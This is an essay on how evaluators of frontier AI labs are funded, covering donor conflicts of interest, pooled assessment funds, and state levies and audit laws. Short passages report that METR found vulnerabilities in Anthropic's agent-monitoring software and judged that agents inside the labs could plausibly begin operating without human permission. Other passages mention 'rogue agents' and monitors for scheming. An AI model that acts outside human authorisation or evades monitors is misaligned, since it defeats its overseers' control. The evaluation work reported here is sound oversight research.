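METR's ban covers the labs' employees but not their investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also took part, according to the EA Forum's page on Anthropic. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, one of METR's donors, and Tallinn's money reaches METR through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, which funds other organisations that study frontier AI.

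Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* puts Tallinn's 2025 grant at $548,000, most of it matching funds. That is less than 4% of the $15 million METR was seeking, so METR could lose it without much harm. Tallinn is also a prominent critic of the industry. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* recounts that the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research. He has described his policy, roughly, as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. The record of the funding round shows he bought Anthropic shares, but it is much harder to find out whether he has sold any.

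*Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that is to reinvest the returns. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article from the day Anthropic went public, which put the expected value of the investment in the billions. Moskovitz told the newspaper that the couple had invested to promote safety, and he has publicly worried that AI is advancing too fast for society to control. Neither account mentions a sale of the stake.

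Moskovitz can no longer spend the profits on himself after the transfer. But the nonprofit vehicle will have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise, so its managers still have a reason to want the company to do well. It is also unclear where the shares are now held. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, had $7.9 billion in assets in June 2024, and both of them were directors. The tax figures in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* end that month and don't break down the foundation's investments. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*.

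Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, a public summary of its internal rules, defines a conflict of interest as a conflict between a person's private interests and their duties at Coefficient. Staff who investigate grants must list their relevant relationships and financial interests and update the list at least once a year. A grant officer who accepts a $60 bottle of wine from a grantee must disclose it. Coefficient's lawyers can then recommend disclosing a conflict to the other people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the staff member off the case. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list. These rules are sensible for employees, but they don't cover what the main donors own, even a stake worth billions.

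Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He defended philanthropy's role, arguing that governments will not move as fast and that companies should not regulate themselves. Smith asked about groups such as Redwood Research, which worked with METR on the OpenAI investigation and had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Berger said such groups would not exist without philanthropy, and he is probably right. But Smith also describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and a likely channel for their giving, so Coefficient has a reason to stay on good terms with them even if Moskovitz sells all the shares he bought.

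Most of the lab employees' wealth is still in shares. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Some sold earlier, after the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth in February. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Transformer valued that promise at $37.8 billion in March, and at the November share price it was worth $112 billion.

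Some of this money will probably go to evaluators. Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has said that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" to nonprofits that might do the reviews, as Transformer reported. A reviewer funded by such gifts owns no Anthropic shares, but its budget still depends on their price. Employees' money is also becoming harder to separate from the company's. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would match its employees' donations of shares, and the company plans to put 5% of its own shares into a public benefit fund.

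TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises another problem. If AI shares fall, so does the money for checking AI companies, perhaps just when the checks matter most. For Transluce, a halving of Anthropic's share price could cost as much as losing half of its Anthropic donors, even if no report had offended anyone. The risk is smaller for Coefficient, since most of what it has given so far came from Facebook. Company payment would not solve the problem, because a lab short of cash can cut its evaluator's fee.

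### Bak-Coleman's objection

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, published on 28 November, argues that evaluators funded in this way don't deserve to be called independent. His target is the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce, and its open letter on embedded evaluators. He doesn't set the argument out in numbered steps, but it has five premises:

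1. Labs already employ people to check their products, so the case for bringing in outsiders rests on the outsiders being independent.
2. An organisation can't make itself independent by saying that it is. It has to look free of undue influence to a reasonable outside observer.
3. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, and those charities create and finance the evaluators.
4. Staff move freely between the companies, the charities and the evaluators.
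5. People would not accept this arrangement in other industries, and putting a nonprofit between the company and the evaluator doesn't remove the influence.

He concludes that the public has little reason to trust these evaluators as independent overseers, and asks whether they have only manufactured the appearance of independence.

The second premise is hard for METR to dispute because Bak-Coleman takes the test from METR's own conflict policy. Under that policy, staff imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and consider whether a reasonable person with no ties to METR would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test to the whole field, asking readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator was called "Cleaner Futures".

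Bak-Coleman's comparison is effective but a little unfair. He also cites tobacco, where Philip Morris itself paid for a foundation on smoking. Moskovitz, by contrast, made his fortune at Facebook, does not run Anthropic and publicly worries about what it is doing. The comparison fits gifts from Anthropic's founders much better. Bak-Coleman also treats the twelve organisations largely as one system, with a few exceptions. A grant worth 4% of what an evaluator needs and gifts worth 32% of its revenue both count as links to AI wealth, but create very different degrees of dependence.

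### Which replies work

The evaluators can point out that their donors attach no conditions. This partly answers the claim that influence passes through the nonprofit, because a donor with no say over topics or drafts can't soften a report. But donors also decide which organisations grow. Transformer expects Anthropic employees to favour groups whose work makes the company look responsible, such as those whose evaluations feed into its safety policy, and to give little to groups like PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. If so, the donors could shape the field without contacting an evaluator, and a rule against editorial control would not stop them.

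Having many donors is a better answer to the claim that billionaires with AI investments finance the evaluators. METR's supporters include a government body and old foundations whose money came from oil and computer hardware, and their giving doesn't depend on Anthropic's share price. The number of donors matters less than whether they would all stop giving at the same time. Fifty donors who worked at Anthropic would hold the same shares, so a fall in the price would hit them all. If METR published the amounts its donors give, outsiders could judge this risk, as they already can in part for Transluce.

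Divestment directly addresses the link between the billionaires and the companies. Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have sold their shares or moved them into charitable vehicles, and he replies that he is concerned with the structure, not individuals. That is a good answer when a charity still holds the shares, but a weak one when the donor has sold them, because a sale removes part of the structure he objects to. The Rockefeller Family Fund, whose wealth came from the company that became ExxonMobil, helped pay for journalists' investigations of what Exxon knew about climate change. In 2016 it announced that it would sell its fossil fuel holdings. Its money still came from oil, but it no longer stood to gain if oil companies did well.

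If Moskovitz had sold his stake when it was worth $500 million, he would have had far less to give away a year later. Many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares yet anyway. Until they can, an evaluator that wants to look independent has reason to refuse their gifts, as METR does, even though many of the donors mean well.

A funding policy does not address the movement of staff between companies, charities and evaluators. An evaluator could return every donation and still employ people who used to work at a lab or hope to work at one.

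METR's record is the best evidence that its donors haven't made it timid. According to METR's list of its work, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also assessed the four labs and concluded that agents running inside them plausibly had the means and motive to start operating without human permission on a small scale, though not the means to hide a large operation from an active investigation. METR published these findings under its own name, though they were unwelcome to the companies.

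The record supports METR's independence in fact, while Bak-Coleman is mostly concerned with how independent it looks. The record is also limited as evidence, because readers can't see the studies METR chose not to do, and many of METR's donors give because they fear AI, so alarming findings may please them. A list of alarming reports will not reassure officials who think the evaluators belong to a movement. Comparing how the same evaluator treats different labs would be more informative. An evaluator whose donors hold Anthropic shares could criticize OpenAI harshly without costing those donors money, so readers should check whether it is equally harsh about Anthropic when the evidence is equally bad.

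## The case for a common fund that picks the evaluators

An evaluator that charges fees depends on the lab that pays them, and one that takes gifts may depend on people who own the lab's shares. A common fund still spends the industry's money, but a separate body holds that money and chooses the evaluators. Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government money to paying Accenture itself, but no one has yet set up a common fund to pay for evaluations of frontier models.

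Industries have pooled money for inspection before. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the first TÜV, one of the private bodies that inspect cars, machinery and medical devices. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, two AI policy researchers, proposed the TÜV as a model for AI in Tech Policy Press in July 2025.

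The comparison helps their case less than they suggest. The owners wanted strict inspectors because the boilers stood in their own factories and they shared the insurance losses, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on strangers. The TÜVs have also moved away from pooling, so manufacturers now choose and pay them directly. The French company PIP paid TÜV Rheinland to certify its quality controls while it filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, until French health inspectors caught the company in 2010.

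### How a common fund works

Take Halden, the imaginary lab whose new model might help someone make a biological weapon. In a well-designed fund, the assessment would go like this:

1. Halden pays in by a formula. If it spends $40 billion on AI data centres and the rate is 0.05%, it owes $20 million.
2. The fund's managers set the conditions an evaluator must meet and keep a list of those that qualify. For this job they leave out anyone who owns Halden shares or sells Halden other services.
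3. The managers choose an evaluator from the list and agree with it what to test, including the stronger model that Halden's engineers use.
4. The fund pays a fee fixed before the work begins, so the findings can't change it.
5. The evaluator delivers its report to the fund. Halden can point out errors of fact and ask for trade secrets to come out, but the fund decides what to publish.

Halden has to promise access when it joins the fund, or the evaluator will have nothing to test. The fund's managers could choose the evaluator by competitive tender, by their own judgment or by lottery, the method used for pollution auditors in an experiment in Gujarat, India. A lottery is the hardest method to manipulate, but it suits a field in which any qualified firm can do any job. AI evaluators such as SecureBio and Apollo are not interchangeable, so the managers would have to use judgment, and the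 labs would have a reason to lobby them.

### Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put the top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so contributions would range from $9.5 million to $50 million. They say this is roughly what S&P 500 companies pay their financial auditors. Foundations could also contribute to the fund.

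If six companies paid, the number that signed the White House Accord, the fund would collect between $57 million and $300 million a year. The lower figure is less than the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget, and the higher one is more than Anthropic expects to invest each year under its agreement with Accenture. The lower figure would pay for 95 basic audits at $600,000 each. If the most demanding kind of audit costs $5 million a year for each lab, the fund could audit all six for $30 million a year. The industry could therefore afford a thorough common programme at a rate its shareholders would hardly notice.

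The formula favours companies that rent their computing power. Google and Meta build most of their own data centres, but Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, and rent generally counts as a running cost. Anthropic could therefore be charged far less than Google even if its models were just as capable. Google could also argue that most of its data centres serve search and cloud customers and should not count. A charge on all spending on computing for AI, owned or rented, would be harder to avoid, but someone independent would still have to check the figures.

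An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would need a track record in red-teaming and good security, and would use approved methods, which the fund would update as the technology changes. They could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face penalties. The proposal doesn't specify the penalties. This gap matters because a voluntary fund can do little to a company beyond expelling it.

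The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators, one of which Accenture fails, would make good eligibility rules for a common fund. In an open letter they are only a hope, but a fund could enforce them by refusing to pay any evaluator that failed them. The Forum also asks labs to admit several organisations and let them say publicly where their conclusions differ. A fund could send two teams to the same lab, which a lab paying its own evaluator has little reason to do.

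Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate evaluators away from a company after a set period, as Britain does with the auditors of listed companies. Those companies must generally invite bids for the audit at least every ten years and change firms after twenty. AI evaluators would have to rotate much sooner, since no frontier lab has existed for twenty years. But few evaluators exist, and after the fund excluded those with conflicts of interest, perhaps one or two teams could assess a given model's biological risks. Requiring a long track record would keep the pool small, so the fund should set aside some of its money for newcomers, who could start as the second team.

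### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes that Congress create a clearinghouse for AI audits. AI companies that opted in would pay a fee. With the federal government's backing, the clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them to audits and oversee the private firms that do the auditing.

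The main difference between the clearinghouse and the AI Assessment Fund is that someone outside the industry would supervise the clearinghouse's auditors. A nonprofit that the labs founded might quietly lower its standards to keep them paying. The clearinghouse would have less reason to, and could remove a lax auditor from its list. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state's SB 813 provides for certified independent verifiers by 2028. A national body could start with those verifiers.

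Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under federal supervision partly because they think federal agencies have become weaker. They cite the Supreme Court cases *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' habit of deferring to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. They expect more partisan influence on agencies as a result. But that worry also applies to their own clearinghouse. An administration that controlled the assignments could send a lenient auditor to a friendly company and a hostile one to a critic. Assigning auditors by published criteria and recording each decision would make this harder to hide.

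The fee is also optional, so labs need a reason to pay it. Access to government contracts, or some protection from lawsuits for companies with a clean audit, might be enough. Without such a benefit, only the careful labs would join.

### What the labs' existing fund pays for

The labs already have a common fund, but it pays for research. They set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *AI Safety Fund* page gives the fund's size as "$10 million+". Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed, as did the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn.

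The fund's first grants, in 2024, went to researchers it had invited to develop new ways of testing models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the money could support only research on deployed models. The second round drew more than 100 proposals and gave over $5 million to the 11 recipients listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research was to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, SecureBio was to test whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois was to study agents' ability to mount cyberattacks.

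This work is useful, but it is different from assessing the contributors. A research grant produces a method that anyone can use, and if the method shows that models in general are dangerous, no contributor suffers more than its rivals. But an assessment judges one company's model, perhaps weeks before release, and could cost that company a great deal of money. The AI Safety Fund has never had to publish such an assessment of a company that funds it. We know from its record that competing labs will pool modest sums, but not whether they would keep paying after a bad report.

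Research grants can even create the conflicts of interest that an assessment fund is meant to remove. Apollo's policy rules out grants from organisations it evaluates, yet Apollo took a grant from a pool that several of those organisations had funded. Because the money was mixed, the grant may technically comply with the policy, and no single lab could have withdrawn it. But some of the money still came from the labs, and Bak-Coleman would ask what difference the intermediary made, which depends on who runs it.

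The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, administered the AI Safety Fund at first. In *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory committee that included independent experts. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum, which is the contributors' own industry body, then took over the fund and now manages the money. There is no sign that it did so to gain control, and someone had to look after the grants. But Koivula and Tlaie cite Meridian's role as a precedent for independent administration, and propose that the Forum seed their fund by expanding this one. An assessment fund's founding documents should name a successor administrator in advance, and should bar the contributors and their industry body from ever taking over.

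### The Health Effects Institute and the Six Cities study

The best precedent is the Health Effects Institute, a Boston nonprofit that has studied the health effects of vehicle emissions since 1980. It typically gets half of its core money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from the world's vehicle makers, according to Wikipedia's *Health Effects Institute*. The two sides had been fighting over emissions rules for years, and each distrusted research the other had paid for. The institute's first chair was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor President Nixon had fired, so neither side could easily accuse him of serving the other.

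The sponsors do not pick the studies they pay for. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the research, and a second committee, which had no part in choosing it, reviews the results. The institute publishes the findings with the reviewers' comments, whether or not the sponsors like them. HEI Energy, its affiliate for oil and gas research, has backers that include ExxonMobil and the EPA, and it states in *Sponsors* that it also selects, oversees and reviews all its research independently of them.

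The Health Effects Institute also takes no position on policy. According to its slides, its board feared that if it backed a rule, people would read its later results as support for a position it had already taken. Similarly, an AI evaluation fund that campaigned for a pause in AI development would confirm some officials' suspicion that evaluators belong to a movement, however careful its tests were.

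The institute's hardest case began with a 1993 Harvard study of six American cities. The researchers followed more than 8,000 people for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, as Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel* recounts. A second study, using American Cancer Society data on 552,138 people, also linked fine particles to early death. In 1997 the EPA relied on the two studies to set strict new limits. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the Harvard team had promised its subjects confidentiality and would not give the records to companies that wanted to discredit the work.

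The EPA, industry and members of Congress all called for an independent reanalysis, and Harvard agreed to give the institute the data. The institute appointed an expert panel, which chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked the data against original records and repeated the calculations. It then tried other statistical methods and tested other explanations, such as income, climate and access to health care. In 2000 it reported a difference of 28% between the cleanest and dirtiest cities, almost the same as the original 26%. It also reported findings the first researchers had not stressed, including a stronger effect among people with less education.

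Opponents of the rules found this result hard to dismiss because they had asked for the reanalysis before anyone knew how it would come out, a body they helped to fund had run it, and the team had seen everything. The EPA had also taken a risk, since it paid for half of the institute's core budget and the reanalysis could have discredited the evidence for the agency's own rules. An AI fund would have to check claims that its funders depend on, and this reanalysis is the closest the institute has come to doing that.

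The reanalysis did more to settle whether the original numbers were sound than to settle what the government should do about them. A House committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data in 2013. In 2020 the American Lung Association was still citing the reanalysis to the EPA, which by then wanted to give less weight to studies whose raw data were not public.

Most of the institute's work also carries less commercial risk than an AI assessment would, because a finding that exhaust fumes kill people hurts every carmaker, while a finding that Halden's model can help build a weapon hurts Halden and helps its competitors. Halden therefore has a stronger reason to resist a report than Ford had, but Halden's competitors have a reason to defend the fund.

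### Who controls the board and the budget

Contributors who lose the power to choose their own evaluator could try to regain it through the fund's board, a danger the labs' own plans illustrate. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies intend to create a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Demis Hassabis's earlier version, funded by the labs, would have tested models that companies volunteered, up to thirty days before release. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* objects that this puts measurement inside the institutions being measured.

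FINRA is a better model than that objection implies, but only if the labs copy all of it. American law makes most brokers join, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and FINRA's board has more public members than industry ones. A body with no supervisor, which labs could choose whether to join and which tested only the models they volunteered, would have little in common with FINRA except industry funding. A fund needs the labs' technical knowledge, for instance to learn how a safeguard works, but an advisory panel can supply that without having a vote on which evaluators the fund hires.

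Contributors can also control a fund by deciding each year how much it gets. If the managers have to ask the labs for next year's money, they will think about the labs when they choose this year's evaluators. A fixed formula prevents this, as long as the contributors can't change it by themselves. The Health Effects Institute gets some security from multi-year grants. EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2015-2020)* records a $25 million award for April 2015 to March 2020. Outsiders should check the fund as well as the labs. In 1986, when the EPA and 24 manufacturers were funding the institute, Congress had its audit office examine the institute's structure, internal controls and credibility, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986).

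### Leaving, antitrust and free-riding

A contributor can still leave. Suppose one lab gives $50 million, another gives $20 million and three others give $10 million each. If the largest contributor leaves after a bad report, the fund loses half its income. A formula that bases contributions on spending makes this problem worse, because the company that pays the most also has the most power to threaten the fund. The fund could require two years' notice and hold a year's income in reserve, which would give it time to finish any assessment under way and find other money. It could also make leaving embarrassing by announcing each departure and listing the assessments then in progress, but it couldn't prevent a lab from leaving.

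Government funding can end too. In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which the Health Effects Institute names in *HEI Sponsors*. An institute with two kinds of sponsor can at least survive for a while after losing one.

Antitrust law is a more manageable problem. Competitors who pool money can use the pool to restrain competition. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued carmakers for using a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to install better ones, and they settled. AI labs could misuse a common fund in the same way, by agreeing on when to release models or holding down what evaluators earn. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with civil society involved. The fund should also keep each lab's plans from the others and let evaluators take other work at whatever price they can get. The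 labs could use an existing Justice Department procedure to ask in advance whether it would object.

Free-riding is harder to solve. A lab that stays out saves its contribution and still benefits if the fund's work makes the public trust AI more. The problem is severe for research funds, since anyone can use a published method. It is milder for assessments, because a fund can reserve them for its members, and a lab without an assessment may have trouble selling to hospitals or banks. Koivula and Tlaie would add to that pressure through insurers, who could charge assessed companies less. They admit that insurers would struggle to price risks that could affect the whole world at once, so they also want laws that make developers liable for harm.

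The White House Accord's signatories are due to hire their own auditors by the end of December, so private contracts are arriving before the common fund. A company that already has an auditor it likes will see little reason to pay for one it can't choose. The labs most likely to join the fund voluntarily are those that expect to pass, and the fund can do nothing about the others unless a law makes them contribute.

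## The case for compulsory levies and public budgets

A levy is a common fund that no company can leave. Halden would owe it for as long as it did business where the law applied, however much it disliked a report on its model. The law also sets the formula for payments, and Halden's rivals would have to pay too, including those that would never have joined a voluntary fund.

A levy is only a way of collecting money. A government can spend the proceeds on its own testers, on private evaluators chosen by a public body, or on an office that reads reports from auditors the labs hire. New York and Illinois authorised charges on frontier labs in 2026, but neither law sets aside any of the money for testing models.

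### Four levies already in force

Other industries have paid for their own oversight for decades, and the arrangements differ more than the word "levy" suggests.

| Levy | Base | Rate | Who sets the budget | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for the US audit regulator, the PCAOB | Market value of listed companies, with a smaller charge on brokers | No fixed rate; each company pays its share of the budget | The regulator's board, with approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission | Politicians can shrink or abolish the regulator |
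| US drug makers' fees to the FDA | Each application, plus a yearly charge for drugs on sale | $4.7 million per application with clinical data in fiscal 2026 | Congress, after the agency negotiates with the industry | The industry helps to set the agency's deadlines |
| EU Digital Services Act fee | Number of users in the EU | A share of the cost, up to 0.05% of worldwide profit | European Commission | Companies making a loss pay nothing |
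| British gambling levy | What operators keep after paying winners | 0.1% to 1.1% | Ministers, who divide whatever comes in | Income rises when gamblers lose more |

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron, works out its budget first, then divides the bill among listed companies by market value. Companies pay because an auditor may not sign a clean opinion for a client that is behind on its fee. The board inspects accounting firms, but most of its money comes from those firms' clients, so a firm that gets a bad inspection can't retaliate by withholding money.

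Since 1992, drug makers have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. They pay whether or not the agency approves the drug, and the fees cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. The money let the FDA hire reviewers, and reviews that had often taken more than two years now usually take about one.

In return for paying fees, drug companies got a say in how the FDA works. Every five years the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry's trade groups, and Congress then renews the fees. Under the current goals, the agency aims to finish 90% of standard reviews of new drugs within ten months of accepting the application. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems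 than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data, and the size of the effect is still uncertain. AI labs would want deadlines even more than drug makers do, since a delay of a few months could let a competitor overtake them. A legislature that charges labs for evaluations should therefore not let them negotiate the timetable along with the fee.

The EU's Digital Services Act charges online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU for the cost of supervising them. The European Commission estimates this cost and divides it among the platforms by number of users, with each fee capped according to profit. Meta and TikTok sued, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions addressed to them on procedural grounds. The Commission had set its method for counting users in the decisions themselves, but the Act required a separate legal instrument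 that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court let the fees stand for up to a year while the Commission corrected this.

A new legal instrument does not resolve Meta's other complaint. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has and however much supervision it needs, and the profitable platforms cover its share.

In Britain, gambling companies used to pay for research and treatment through donations. Their licences required them to give something but set no minimum, and some gave token sums. Much of the money went to a charity, GambleAware, which helped pay for National Health Service (NHS) clinics. In 2022 NHS England announced it would stop taking this money, partly because patients were uneasy about its source. A compulsory levy replaced the donations in April 2025. Half of it goes to treatment, which the NHS now arranges, 30% to prevention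 and 20% to research. The money still comes from gambling companies, but they no longer choose who receives it and can't threaten to withhold it.

Under the British levy, the rate is set first and spending depends on what it raises, whereas the PCAOB sets its budget first and divides it among companies. The PCAOB's method is a safer way to fund AI watchdogs. If every AI company's shares fell by half, a regulator funded this way would lose nothing, because each company would still owe the same fraction of the same total. Evaluators that depend on gifts of AI shares don't have this protection.

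### What to charge AI companies on

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal, but it was still making a loss. A levy based on profit, as the EU's cap is, would raise nothing from it. A levy on revenue at the same 0.05% rate would raise $25 million. Stan estimates that the computing credits for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in cost about $400,000, so OpenAI's payment alone would cover the computing for about 60 such investigations, though not the investigators' salaries.

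Profit is the worst base for a levy on this industry. The labs put whatever money they can raise into computing power, so a levy on profit would reward the ones that spend fastest. It would also fall mainly on companies like Google, whose profits come largely from other businesses.

Revenue is easier to measure because listed companies already publish audited figures. But a lab earns no direct revenue from a model it keeps for its own engineers, and such a model may be its most dangerous. A law would also have to settle whether to count all sales made through a cloud company or only the part that reaches the lab.

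A charge on computing power would cover models that labs use only internally, since training and running them takes the same machines whether or not the lab sells access. Labs would pay less for more efficient models, however, even though needing less computing power does not make a model safer. The charge would also depend on records that only the lab and its suppliers hold.

A levy could be based on market value, which companies can't easily understate. But market value reflects investors' hopes more than risk, and it works badly for private companies, whose value is known only when they raise money. A charge on the number of users would fall hardest on free services and collect little from a lab that sells a powerful model to a few governments. A fee for each new model would closely follow the evaluators' workload, but it would give labs a reason to describe new models as minor updates.

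The best choice is probably to fix the budget first and then split it among companies in proportion to their AI revenue, with a minimum payment for any company that trains models above a certain size. The minimum would cover a lab that has a dangerous model but few customers.

### New York's charge and Illinois's audits

New York is the clearest American example of a levy on frontier labs. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the text of the law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)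 Act*, the department charges these developers "in pro rata shares" for the office's direct and indirect costs. From 1 January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying.

The law doesn't specify what each company's share should be proportional to. Suppose the office costs $30 million a year (an invented figure) and three companies owe it money. Halden has revenue of $50 billion, all from AI. A search company has $400 billion, including $49 billion from AI, and a start-up has $1 billion, all from AI.

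| Basis for the shares | Halden | Search company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total revenue | $3.3 million | $26.6 million | $0.07 million |
| Revenue from AI | $15 million | $14.7 million | $0.3 million |

The choice could therefore more than quadruple Halden's bill, and labs will lobby the department over it. The department should set out its formula in a formal regulation before it sends the first bills, or it may lose a case like those the General Court ruled on.

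The financial penalties for not paying are weak. After a hearing, the office can demand the amount owed plus a civil penalty, but the penalty specific to non-payment is only "an amount equal to the assessments owed". A developer that fails to file its disclosure statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The ban on operating without payment is a much stronger threat, if the state is willing to enforce it.

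New York's money pays for an office that receives incident reports and summaries of the labs' own risk assessments, but not for anyone to check them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors, but an amendment removed this requirement. The pro rata charge was added only in the final version, so in effect the state has a reliable way to collect money without the audits that could have been its main use.

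Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and its internal controls. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law of its kind. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

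According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer except its fee, the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must be given unredacted material where it reasonably needs it. The first rule would exclude a firm with Accenture's ties to Anthropic if "financial interest" covers sales partnerships as well as shares.

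Illinois also lets its agency charge large developers a pro rata share of the cost of running the law. So a lab will make two payments, one to the state under a formula and one to an auditor it chooses. The state could instead have collected both payments and assigned the auditor itself, and it already has most of what it would need to do so.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. OpenAI takes in $1 million in revenue about every ten minutes. That amount is also no more than the price of a single audit at AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels. The embarrassment of missing a public deadline will probably do more than the fine to deter developers from skipping the audit.

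Critics doubted that competent auditors would exist. One Illinois legislator, quoted in CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as one. Amendments then clarified who could conduct audits and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028, drawing on requests from the state's emergency agency, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, and Anthropic. TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected that there were no national standards or certification. The objection is fair, although the delay gives evaluators some time to agree on standards.

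A state levy is easier to escape than a national one because a company can leave the state, but no lab is likely to do that over a fee of this size. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

### Why California's bills kept losing their audits

California legislators have written audit mandates into several bills, but none of the mandates became law. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the attempts. Earlier versions of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, and SB 243, its law on companion chatbots, would have required yearly audits by outsiders, but both bills passed without that requirement. AB 1064, another chatbot bill, lost its audit requirement before the governor vetoed it.

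Business groups told the committee they opposed mandates because auditors should have credentials, follow professional standards and face legal consequences for misconduct, and the existing supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent". The argument is circular, since few firms will train auditors for work that no one has to buy. California chose to build the profession first. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 2028 to write the criteria for independent verification organisations.

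The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly states that no one is required to hire such an organisation. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The law allows an evaluator to take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This writes a rule close to Apollo's policy into state law.

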